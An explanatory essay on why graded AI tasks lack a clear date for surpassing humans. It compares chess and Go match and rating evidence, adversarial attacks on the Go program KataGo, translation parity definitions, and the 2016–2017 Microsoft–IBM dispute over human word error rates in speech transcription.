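# Why AI tasks with graded output quality lack a clear moment of surpassing humans

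## What does it take to say that a machine has passed humans at a task?

Researchers who follow the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often want to know when machines became better than people at a task. Most of them would accept certain dates for chess and Go, despite some argument over details, but they disagree about the several dates claimed for translation and speech transcription. Much of the disagreement arises because translations and transcripts vary in quality by degrees, rather than ending in a win or a loss as a game does.

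FIDE (2026), the International Chess Federation, set rules for the 2026 world championship match that guarantee a winner. The champion, Gukesh D, and the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, play a match of fourteen games, and whoever reaches 7.5 points wins. If they are level after fourteen games, they play faster games, then even faster ones, and finally single games with three minutes on each clock until somebody wins one.

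Suppose two translators put the same paragraph of a German newspaper into English. One keeps every qualification and produces a stiff sentence of sixty words. The other writes three sentences that an English reader would enjoy, but omits a "probably". A lawyer may prefer the first version and an editor the second, and both can give good reasons. Translation is a graded task, meaning that people judge its output as better or worse on some scale, and no fixed rules determine a winner.

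### Why researchers want a date

The main use of such dates is to measure speed. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, is a typical study. It estimates how long machines took to cross the human range, the span of performance from a beginner to the best human at a task. In chess, that range runs from about 800 to 2882 on the Elo scale, a rating computed from game results. In Go, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), it runs from 30 kyu, the beginner's grade, to at least 9 dan professional. To calculate the number of years, a researcher needs one date for when machines entered the range and another for when they left it.

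AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of these studies, lists five tasks. Four are games (chess, Go, English draughts and the computer game StarCraft), and the fifth is the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The index is a stub, so the choice of tasks may reflect only what the researchers had time for. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, began with the same question but ran into difficulties when it also covered text summarisation, visual art and manual dexterity, along with poker and image classification. It reports that developers had tested some programs only against experts, so the programs could not be compared with beginners or average humans. In other tasks, the machine's work differed in kind from the human's, and a number would have hidden the difference. The project turned mostly to describing how machines and people go wrong.

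A date would also interest anyone deciding when to hand a job over to a machine. A 2018 post on Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, presents a simple model of this decision. People make errors at a constant rate, *h*, while the machine's error rate falls exponentially and meets the human rate at time *t*\*. A right answer is worth *R* and a wrong one a smaller amount, *W*. Until *t*\*, an employer who always uses whichever makes fewer errors gets *R* − (*R* − *W*)*h* per decision, however fast the machine is improving. After *t*\*, the value per decision climbs towards *R*, steeply at first. If the machine's error rate halves every two years, half of the total gain arrives within two years of *t*\*.

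That moment *t*\* is a crossing date, the time at which a machine's score first exceeds a chosen human baseline on a chosen measure. The human baseline is the measured performance of the particular people compared with the machine. The model has only one human error rate, but real people differ. If the baseline comes from more careful people, who make half as many errors, the crossing date for the same machine moves later by exactly one halving time of the machine's error rate, which is two years in the example. If they make a quarter as many errors, it moves four years later.

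### Four things a crossing date needs

Dating the point at which a machine passed humans at a task requires choosing a scale for rating the work, a human baseline, a judge or scoring rule that rates each piece, and a sample of test items. People who announce a date have made all four choices, though they do not always state them all.

Chess provides nearly everything needed to compare a machine with humans. The scoring rule is in FIDE's Laws of Chess (2022), which make checkmate a win and stalemate a draw. FIDE acknowledges in the preface that the laws cannot cover every situation, and leaves room for the arbiter's judgement. But arbiters rule on matters such as a wrongly set clock or a displaced piece, and do not score the quality of moves. Wins and draws add up to points, so the scoring rule also provides the scale.

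The championship then supplies an obvious human to beat. If the champion or challenger withdraws, FIDE has named Anish Giri as the first replacement, followed by Fabiano Caruana and then the highest-rated player who has played enough games. Nobody has to pick test items, because the players produce the positions themselves, under the same time limits. A match in which a machine replaces one of the players can use the same arrangements.

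An experimenter who wants to compare a machine with human translators first has to choose a scale. Evaluators commonly separate accuracy (whether the translation keeps the source's meaning) from fluency (whether it reads naturally). *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) points out that a human translation can score higher than a machine translation on one and lower on the other, so "better" has no settled meaning until someone picks one scale or decides how to weigh the two. The experimenter also needs a number to represent the chosen quality. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls the quality a criterion and the number a metric, and warns that evaluators confuse them. An evaluator who does so can identify the exact month when a machine's number passed a human's while knowing rather little about the translations themselves.

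Researchers also have to decide the conditions for the human baseline. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with people across a range of mental abilities. They want a large sample of people to do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions, answer format and access to outside tools. Access to tools matters a good deal for a translator, who might want to use a dictionary or look up the people named in the article. It also matters how long she gets and whether she has time for a second draft. A machine can more easily pass a human baseline if the translator is rushed and has no dictionary.

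Someone also has to judge the output, and *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) identifies three decisions that could affect the outcome: who the raters are, how much of the surrounding text they see, and how the experimenter obtains the human translations.

Researchers can use fewer judges by scoring outputs against a human reference, which is a transcript or translation made by a person. A program can then measure how far each output departs from the reference. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) explains that one sentence can have quite different translations that are equally correct. Even a perfect translation therefore loses points if its wording or structure is far from the reference.

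Good translators differ by a measurable amount. *PaliBench* (2026) compares three published translators, Bodhi, Sujato and Thanissaro, on 1,700 passages of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It scores the similarity between numerical representations of their texts, with 1 for a perfect match. The average for each pair of translators lay between 0.859 and 0.891, and for some single passages it fell to about 0.5. These scores don't show which translator was right, but they make it hard to treat any one of the three as the standard. *PaliBench* instead divides a machine's distance from the centre of the three human versions by the translators' own average distance from it. A machine with a ratio below 1 is within the usual spread of the humans. This is a sensible way to use several references, though a translation could be better than all three and still score badly because it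 is unusual.

Many announcements about graded tasks claim human parity, meaning that a machine's output is as good as that of a stated group of humans on a stated test. Hassan and colleagues first define parity intuitively, as a bilingual person judging a machine's translation and a human's to be of equivalent quality. They then adopt a statistical definition, under which a machine reaches parity if human judges' scores for its translations do not differ significantly from their scores for the human translations over a whole test set. They add that parity in this sense does not mean the machine is better than the humans or makes no mistakes.

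Under the statistical definition, parity is easier to find on a small test, because with few sentences only a large gap would count as significant. A machine that improves steadily will also normally reach parity before its crossing date on the same test, because a score slightly below the human score may not differ significantly from it.

Finally, the result depends on the test items. Hassan and colleagues limit their definition of parity to one test set and one set of human translations, and say that parity on these does not automatically carry over to other subjects or language pairs. A sample of news reports is evidence about news reports, so poems and rental contracts would need their own samples, which might well give different dates for when machines passed humans.

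### Better than which humans?

"Better than humans" could mean better than a typical person, a professional, or the best person at the task, and a machine might pass the typical person decades before it passes the best. Suppose a tenant in Toronto gets a letter in Portuguese from a landlord in Lisbon, and a machine translates it into English. Most adults in the world can't read Portuguese, so even a poor machine does this better than a typical person. A professional translator is much harder to beat, because she knows what the words for "deposit" and "notice" mean in a lease and can tell whether the landlord is being polite or threatening. The best translator of such letters is even harder to beat.

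Google DeepMind researchers have proposed two different groups of people to compare machines with. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort AI systems into levels. Systems at the lowest level are about as good as an unskilled human, those at the next three levels match at least the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults, and those at the top outperform everybody. The percentiles cover only people with the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare the machine with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and report what share of that sample the machine outperforms.

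On the landlord's letter, a machine could outperform 99 in 100 of the representative adults and still do worse than the median skilled adult, so the two proposals can give opposite impressions of it. Burnell and colleagues had in mind abilities such as memory and reasoning, which every adult has to some degree, and a broad sample makes sense for those. For a trained skill, the narrower group is more informative, but somebody still has to decide whether "skilled" includes every bilingual person or only those who translate for a living.

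The best human's performance is the hardest to estimate. Burnell and colleagues note that it is difficult to put an error margin on the maximum of a sample, and even a representative sample is unlikely to contain the best person alive. Chess avoids this problem because serious players compete against one another and share one rating list, which translators don't have. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) contrast the chess computer Deep Blue, which played Garry Kasparov, with tests of language understanding. In these tests, they argue, researchers often estimate the "human baseline" naively or vaguely and then treat it as an established level that a system need only beat.

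### Tests with an answer key

Some tests lie between games and translation. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the person or machine being tested names up to five categories for each picture, and the answer is right if the picture's label is among them. Because answers are checked against the labels and scored by the percentage that are right, the test meets two of the four requirements, a judge and a scale. The experimenter still has to find the humans and the items.

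The answer key can be wrong. In a reading test that Declerck and colleagues examined, one question asks what changes the motion of a moving object. The key accepts "Mass of the object" but rejects "The object's mass". A person who understands the passage can lose a point on this question, while a machine may earn it by relying on a quirk it learned from the data.

The human scores are a larger problem. Declerck and colleagues looked into how researchers had obtained them for SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English understanding. The scores all appear in one table as "human baselines", but the methods behind them differed. On most of the tests people answered only 100 questions, which in one case was 3% of the number the machines had to answer. Some scores came from a majority vote among several people, which tends to cancel out individual slips, and one was an average of individual scores.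 Recorded hourly pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would drop the single human figure because it hides how widely people vary. They rate each question by the share *p* of the world's population that would get it right, and set its level at −log *p*. With base-10 logarithms, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and a question that 1% can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the world's population, so they prompt a large language model to estimate its results from those of real groups of test-takers. They checked this method on subgroups whose results they knew, but the world figures are still estimates. The method also works only for answers marked right or wrong. Where a test gave partial credit, the researchers converted it to one or the other, so the scale cannot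 show that a translation is fairly good.

The best human performance on ImageNet is hard to establish because hardly anyone labels photographs competitively. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. For a high human score, the researchers relied on one annotator from an earlier study, who had practised on a few hundred images and then had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 more. They say they do not know how well a talented and fully trained person could do. The choice of categories also matters, since people often misidentify dog breeds and a test with fewer breeds would raise human scores. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the same 5.1% figure as the level of an average human, although the AI Impacts researchers used it as the nearest they had to the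 best human score.

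## Why can a game give a date, and how exact is it?

Chess has a world champion and a shared rating list, so a researcher can date the moment machines surpassed humans to the day a machine beat the champion or to the day a machine's rating passed the highest human rating. These two dates are nine years apart.

### From results to ratings

An Elo rating is useful because it yields a prediction. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player who leads an opponent by *d* rating points then has an expected score per game of

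1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

When two players have equal ratings, *d* is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 0.562), or 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only the difference matters, so a player rated 1500 has the same expected score against one rated 1400 as a player rated 2800 has against one rated 2700. FIDE (2023) prints a table in its rating regulations instead of the formula. The table and the formula agree at 100 points and differ slightly for larger leads.

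After a game, each player's rating changes by *K* × (score − expected score). FIDE sets *K* at 10 for anyone who has reached 2400 and at up to 40 for newcomers, so newcomers' ratings move fastest. When a player rated 2700 meets one rated 2600, her expected score is 0.64. If she wins, she gains 10 × (1 − 0.64) = 3.6 points and her opponent loses as many. She loses 6.4 points if she is beaten and 1.4 if she draws. If she wins 64% of such games and loses the rest, the gains and losses cancel and her rating stays the same. If she does better, her rating rises until the predictions match her results, but this can be slow. A top player who is 100 points stronger than her published rating needs about fifty games to make up half the difference.

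A small rating lead matters more over a match than in a single game. Ignoring draws, a player with a 100-point lead has a 0.64 chance of winning each game. Her chance of winning at least four games out of seven, and so a best-of-seven match, is about 0.78. In a best-of-101 match it is over 0.99. With a ten-point lead, her chances are 0.51 per game, 0.53 in a best-of-seven match and only 0.61 in a best-of-101 match. Draws would make the scores vary less, but they can also leave a match tied.

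If a machine gains 50 points a year and plays the champion in a 101-game match once a year, it will almost certainly lose while it is 100 points behind and win once it is 100 points ahead, so its first win will come within about two years of the date its rating passes the champion's. In best-of-seven matches, the same machine has a 22% chance of winning while still 100 points behind, and it gets another chance every year. With short matches, the first win, which is the one people remember, can therefore easily come before the machine is the stronger player.

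### Chess in 1997 and 2006

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, 3½–2½ under standard tournament time limits. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats this match as the point when chess programs became superhuman. But in its study of the human range, AI Impacts says the match does not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. That study uses 2006 instead, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and the highest rating a human had reached was Kasparov's 2851.

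The second position is easier to defend, because six games are very few. The score was tied at 2½ each before the last game. Deep Blue finished with 58% of the points, which FIDE's table converts into a lead of about 60 rating points. If Kasparov had won the last game, the table would have put him about 60 points ahead, so the result of one game could shift the estimate by about 120 points. FIDE would not use such a match for ratings today, since its regulations exclude any match in which one player is unrated.

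The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has kept a rating list of chess programs since 1984. In answers to common questions from about 1995, it says it once thought forty games between two computers was a lot, but had since found that forty games almost never show for certain which is better, and that two equal programs might finish 28–12 in one series and 12–28 in the next. One machine, Mephisto Polgar, was rated 2057 after 94 games and 1973 after 1,693.

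The 2006 date comes from the SSDF's list, which has a different weakness. The computers on it mostly play each other, and the Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every computer's rating wouldn't change any prediction about their games against each other. Those games therefore can't show how the computers' scale lines up with the human one. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games by 435 computers. That many games reduces the uncertainty about which program is better, but not about how the two scales line up.

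Only games between computers and people can align the computer rating scale with the human one. SSDF members arranged several hundred such games in serious tournaments and set the level of their list accordingly. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, they lowered the whole scale three times in 1985 and 1986, by about 90 points in total. They matched the list to Swedish ratings, and estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher for the same strength. As the programs improved, the association found it increasingly hard to arrange meaningful games against humans, so the link between the two scales became harder to check just as the machines approached the champion's strength.

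Rybka's rating was 51 points above Kasparov's record, about a third of the difference between the Swedish and American scales. AI Impacts puts computers at about 800 points in 1957 and 2902 in 2006, an average gain of 43 points a year. At that pace, a 150-point error in aligning the scales would move the crossing date by three and a half years.

Other writers have used ratings to reach different dates. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a post on the history of chess programs, uses the same Swedish list and reports that the program Shredder 9 surpassed human levels by 2005. In *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec graphed computer ratings that reached world-champion level, over 2700, in 1997, but AI Impacts could not find the sources for the graph's numbers. Ratings alone have therefore produced dates of 1997, 2005 and 2006, so the choice between a match and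 a rating explains only part of the disagreement.

### Go in 2016 and 2017

The dates in Go are closer together. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and a stronger version beat Ke Jie of China 3–0 in May 2017. AI Impacts prefers 2017 because Ke was then the top-ranked player in the world. If the question is only when a machine first beat a leading professional in a match, the date is March 2016.

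Neither score alone is strong evidence. If AlphaGo and its opponent had been exactly equal, it would have had a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, and a 12.5% chance of winning three out of three. Lee's one win also showed that the program could still go badly wrong. His surprising 78th move led it to make a series of elementary mistakes before resigning, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

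The same article mentions that the improved AlphaGo, playing online under the name Master before it met Ke, won sixty games without a loss. Even a program with a 95% chance of winning each game would have had less than a one in twenty chance of doing that. The online games were less official than the three against Ke, but they are much better evidence of the program's strength.

AI Impacts accepts that beating Ke did not prove AlphaGo was the better player, and supports its date with an indirect argument. In October 2017 DeepMind revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version had only an 11% chance of winning a game against Ke, it would do as badly against him as it did against the October version, so Ke and the October version would be equally strong. If its chance was higher than 11%, the October version was stronger than Ke. A program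 with an 11% chance per game would win all three games against Ke only about once in 750 attempts, so it seems safe to assume that the May version's chance was higher.

The argument assumes that rating gaps can be combined across a chain of players. If the October version is 363 Elo points above the May version, and the May version is some number of points below Ke, subtraction should give the gap between the October version and Ke. This assumption is reasonable for players who are all trying to play good Go, but it fails completely for a Go player that researchers later built.

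### The weak player that beats a champion

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Like AlphaGo's successors, it learned largely by playing itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to beat KataGo. Each plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns from what works. In the best-known result, the cyclic attack, KataGo ends up with a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, misjudges the danger to the ring, and loses all of it.

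*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. Yet even amateurs beat it easily. FIDE's table would convert a 97% score into a lead of 538 points, which would place the attacker far above KataGo and so above every professional. Whatever ratings one gives to the attacker, KataGo and a decent amateur, at least one of the predicted results between them will be badly wrong.

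KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers. One beat the strongest KataGo network of December 2023 in 65% of games. Wu added positions from that attack to the training, but another attacker beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even though KataGo was searching about a thousand times as deeply as the researchers consider necessary for superhuman play.

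They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they put a program through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the program learned to resist. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the final program when the program searched very deeply. A newly trained attacker won 81% when the program searched less deeply, but 4% when it searched more. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a quite different one, in case that design caused the weakness. An attacker beat this program in 78% of games.

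In those tests, published in June 2024, none of the defences held against a new attacker, though they made attacks harder to find. A human expert could also learn several of the attacks and carry them out without a computer's help. This matters for the crossing date because a person who has studied these attacks is a legal opponent.

Tseng and colleagues still call these programs superhuman, but they separate average performance from worst-case performance. Against opponents who play normal Go, the programs are far better than any person, so 2017 remains a good date for average performance. Their stricter standard is that nobody should be able to lead a program into a losing blunder that a human would not make. The programs that Tseng and colleagues tested in 2024 had not yet reached human level by that standard.

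### Time, hardware and the controls

A match result also depends on how much time and hardware the organisers allow each side. FIDE includes a game in its standard ratings only if each player has a minimum amount of time, which is two hours for a sixty-move game when either player has 2400 points or more. Hardware has no such natural standard. SSDF found that doubling a computer's clock speed added about 70 points. If that still held in 2006, Rybka would have had about 2832 points on a machine half as fast. That is below Kasparov's record, so the computer would have passed it later.

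Better software can instead move the date earlier. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on how much faster computers improved chess programs, estimates that Stockfish 8, a much later program, would have reached Kasparov's level of about 2850 on a desktop computer of 1994, three years before the Deep Blue match. No such program existed in 1994, but the estimate shows that "machines passed humans in 1997" is a statement about one program on one very expensive computer.

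In StarCraft II, where players command armies in real time, people have disagreed about whether the AI's controls were fair. DeepMind announced in January 2019 that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. That version could take in everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to move the view from one part to another. Critics also objected to its bursts of extremely fast and precise commands. A version that had to move the view lost a live game to Komincz the same month. By October, DeepMind had a version with a view similar to a human's and a limit on its rate of commands, and it ranked above 99.8% of active players on the public servers. If the first controls were fair, the defeat of professionals dates to the January announcement. Under the stricter controls, AlphaStar had passed nearly all players by October, but not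 necessarily the best.

The most recent big Go match shows that a score can mislead readers who don't know the conditions of play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer reported the result under the headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. A reader who knew only the headline or the score might well conclude that humans had regained the lead in Go that month.

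But Shin received a two-stone handicap in every game. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, this put him about 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. The estimate presumably assumes that both sides play equally well from there, because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who received the same handicap. Shin also had five hours of thinking time. KataGo ran on four graphics cards, had twenty seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns, as 羊城晚报 reported after Shin lost the first game.

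Lee and Ke had played AlphaGo without a handicap, so Shin's victory doesn't reverse their defeats. It suggests that the remaining gap is about two stones under these time limits, but three games give only a very rough estimate. It was still a considerable achievement, since most people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a good result for Shin.

### What the rules leave open

People in these disputes agree on who won but disagree on what counts as surpassing humans. A researcher who gives 1997 for chess and one who gives 2006 can agree on the result of every game that Deep Blue and Rybka played. They differ over whether beating the champion in a match is enough or whether a machine needs a higher rating, and the rules of chess don't settle that. The rules of Go likewise don't settle whether a program has to withstand opponents who have trained only to exploit its mistakes.

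Chess players have disagreed about whether and when computers surpassed humans. In an undated poll on a computer chess forum, *When did the Computer Surpass Man?*, the answers "1997–1999", "2006" and "not yet" each had 22% of the votes when one member counted. That member had voted "not yet" and suggested that the five greatest experts at playing against computers each play about six games against the best program.

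Someone who doubts that programs have surpassed humans at chess can propose such a test, and both sides would know how to read the score. Later results can also set a latest possible date for the crossing, even if they can't identify the exact year. By 2020 the best program on the Swedish list was 676 points above the human record, a margin too large for a scale error of 150 points to explain. Programs had therefore surpassed humans by then on any reasonable reading of the ratings.

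## Which human transcriber did speech recognition match, and on which errors?

In October 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their speech recognition system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professionals. IBM researchers doubted this and had other professionals transcribe the same recordings. They measured fewer errors than Microsoft had for its transcribers, and concluded in March 2017 that no machine had reached human parity on those recordings. Both teams used the same test and the same measure, and IBM's system was slightly better than Microsoft's, but they reached different conclusions because they had compared their systems with different people.

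### How a transcript gets its score

Both teams used word error rate. A program lines up a transcript with a human reference and counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). If there are *S*, *D* and *I* of these, and the reference has *N* words,

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

An exact copy of the reference scores 0%. A very bad transcript can score over 100%, because it can contain any number of extra words.

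Suppose the reference transcript of a sentence is "uh I don't think she's coming to the theater tonight", and a transcriber writes "I do not think she's coming to a theatre tonight". Omitting "uh" counts as a deletion. Writing "do not" for "don't" counts as a substitution and an insertion, and "a" and "theatre" are two more substitutions. That makes five errors in ten words, although most readers would object only to "a", if anything.

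Testers therefore agree on rules for cleaning up both texts before they count. The rules have a large effect on this sentence:

| Rules applied | Errors | Words in reference | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Remove "uh" | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| Also write contractions in full | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Also accept both spellings | 1 | 11 | 9% |

Suppose a second transcriber writes "I do think she's coming to the theater tonight". Under the full set of rules, her only error is the missing "not", so she also scores 9%. The formula gives every word the same weight, so her transcript gets the same score as the one with "a theatre", even though her error reverses the meaning of the sentence.

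The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the official speech recognition tests and wrote rules of this kind. NIST's *DARPA CSR 1996 Broadcast News Hub-4 Benchmark Test Evaluation* (1996) covers a test on news broadcasts. It removes "um" and "uh" from the reference, requires competing teams to remove them from their output, and writes contractions in full. It also treats "its" and "it's" as the same word, because the two were mixed up in the transcripts used to train the machines. When a speaker breaks off a word, as in "the dollar rose shar- today", a machine may leave out the fragment or write "sharp", but "shape" is an error.

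The scoring rules for telephone conversations don't penalize a system for leaving out an "uh", but they can penalize it for writing one in the wrong place. Microsoft's researchers therefore deleted every hesitation from their system's output before scoring it (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*).

Small differences in spelling can still affect the measured error rate. Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM noticed in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that some reference transcripts had "T. V." where others had "T V". When they removed the full stops from the references and from their system's output, its error rate on one test fell from 8.0% to 7.1%. That 0.9-point drop is larger than the difference between the two human error rates for Switchboard that Microsoft and IBM later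 disputed.

### The test and the old human figure

The disputed test dates from 2000 and has two parts, each with twenty conversations and between 21,000 and 22,000 words. Strangers discuss an assigned topic in the Switchboard part, while friends and relatives talk about whatever they like in the CallHome part. In the first results NIST (2000) published for the two parts together, the best single system had an error rate of 25.4%.

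For years, researchers cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard phone conversations. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reported the figure. Court reporters and temporary employees had transcribed the calls, and linguists and speech scientists then checked over 14,000 words by listening repeatedly and voting on the hard passages. Lippmann got the result from a personal communication, so later researchers could not look up the details. Whether the human rate was 4% or 8% hardly mattered then, because the best machine Lippmann could find had an error rate of 43%.

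By 2016 it mattered a great deal, because machines were below 7% on Switchboard. Microsoft's researchers decided to measure people again.

### Microsoft's ordinary transcripts

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) describe how they measured the error rate of professional transcribers under normal working conditions. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of speech to a commercial transcription company each week. One transcriber typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the text. One week, the researchers added the test recordings to the batch without telling anyone. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

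The paper's abstract reports error rates of 5.8% and 11.0% for its system. A more detailed table lists the Switchboard rate as 5.9% for both the transcribers and the system, with a note that the system made about a dozen fewer errors. The difference isn't statistically significant with either figure. This would count as parity with those transcribers under the statistical definition that Hassan and colleagues later used for translation.

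The transcribers worked under the same conditions as the machine. They heard short pieces of sound from one side of the conversation at a time, so the other speaker never talked over the words they were typing. But they also didn't hear what the other speaker had just said, which often helps a person guess a mumbled word. The researchers then adjusted the human transcripts to fit NIST's conventions, using some trial and error on the test itself. Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the project, admit that this was in effect cheating in the humans' favour.

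### IBM's careful transcripts

Saon and colleagues thought 5.9% was high compared with the old figure of 4%, so they asked IBM's usual transcription company, Appen, for a much more thorough transcription. Appen chose three native speakers of American English who had done well on earlier projects and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Each transcribed the whole test, listening three or four times. This first pass took an estimated twelve to fourteen times the length of the recordings. A senior transcriber then checked all three versions, listening once or twice more.

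| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription company | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM transcriber 1, before and after the check | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM transcriber 2, before and after the check | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM transcriber 3, before and after the check | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

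IBM used the second transcriber's checked version as its human benchmark, with error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Both systems still made more errors than that. Saon and colleagues considered human parity attainable on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" on CallHome.

Stolcke and Droppo point out that IBM picked this transcriber after seeing who had the lowest error rate on the test. That is reasonable for measuring how well a person can do, but it makes the human error rate somewhat lower than expected from any single transcriber hired in the same way. The three checked transcripts have an average error rate of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome.

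IBM's system had a 5.5% error rate on Switchboard, which was lower than the first transcriber's rate even after the check and lower than the third's before the check. The three unchecked transcripts average 5.7%, so IBM could have announced that its system had passed humans if it had used that average as its baseline. On CallHome, even the worst unchecked transcript had a much lower error rate than the system, so no choice among IBM's transcribers would have put the system ahead.

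The two human error rates for Switchboard differ by 0.8 percentage points, or about 170 words out of 21,400. On CallHome they differ by 4.5 points, almost a thousand words. Saon and colleagues trace most of the CallHome difference to words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They dropped "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times and "it" 48 times, while IBM's best transcriber dropped them 20, 18 and 15 times. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers did better on CallHome because they could hear the entire conversation. This seems plausible for calls between relatives, who mention people and events without explaining them.

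Saon and colleagues also thought that Switchboard made machines look better than they were. Of the forty speakers in that part of the test, 36 also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations, so a machine could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by looking at the other four speakers. Microsoft's machine had an average error rate of 7.5% on those four, against 5.9% on the familiar speakers. But the human transcribers, who hadn't trained on any of the speakers, had almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%, so those four were probably just harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out a small advantage from familiar voices, but the comparison makes a large one unlikely.

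### Microsoft's second result

In August 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. A machine therefore matched people on Switchboard in either October 2016 or August 2017, depending on which transcribers are used as the baseline.

One improvement was a component that predicted the next word from everything both speakers had said earlier in the call. Microsoft's transcribers had worked without that context in 2016, so their 5.9% error rate was no longer a fair baseline for the new system. IBM's 5.1% was fairer in this respect.

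The last step in bringing the system to the level of a careful human transcriber was to add a penalty for guessing "uh-huh". Microsoft's researchers added it because their 2016 system often wrote "uh-huh" where a speaker had said "uh". The penalty was a sensible fix for a real fault, and it lowered the error rate from 5.2% to 5.1%, a difference of about twenty words on this test.

Xiong and colleagues left a CallHome result for future work. They concluded that human performance on Switchboard falls within a range, depending on how much effort people put in, instead of treating it as one number as they had before.

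### How far careful people agree

The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which produced many of the standard reference transcripts, studied this effect of effort. *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010) compared careful and quick transcription in three languages. Careful transcribers agreed with each other more often than quick ones did, and transcripts of planned speech were generally more consistent than those of spontaneous speech.

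For English telephone conversations, Stolcke and Droppo cite the consortium's figures of 4.1% to 4.5% disagreement between very careful transcripts and 9.6% between quick ones. These are not quite error rates, since neither transcript in a pair is the standard for the other. But the reference used to measure errors is also a careful transcript, so another careful transcriber should differ from it on roughly 4% of the words, even if she makes hardly any mistakes.

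Most of those differences seem to be matters of opinion. Zayats, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*, report that the consortium classed 95% of the discrepancies between careful transcripts as judgement calls. These involved contractions, fast or unclear speech, and places where speakers stumbled or repeated themselves. The remaining 5%, where one transcriber was plainly wrong, come to about 0.2% of the words.

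A machine that gets below 4% on such a test has therefore probably learned some habits of the people who wrote the reference, as well as how to recognise words. IBM's transcribers knew some of these habits too, because Appen had taught them the conventions. Stolcke and Droppo note that such conventions can make transcribers agree more often without helping them understand the speech better.

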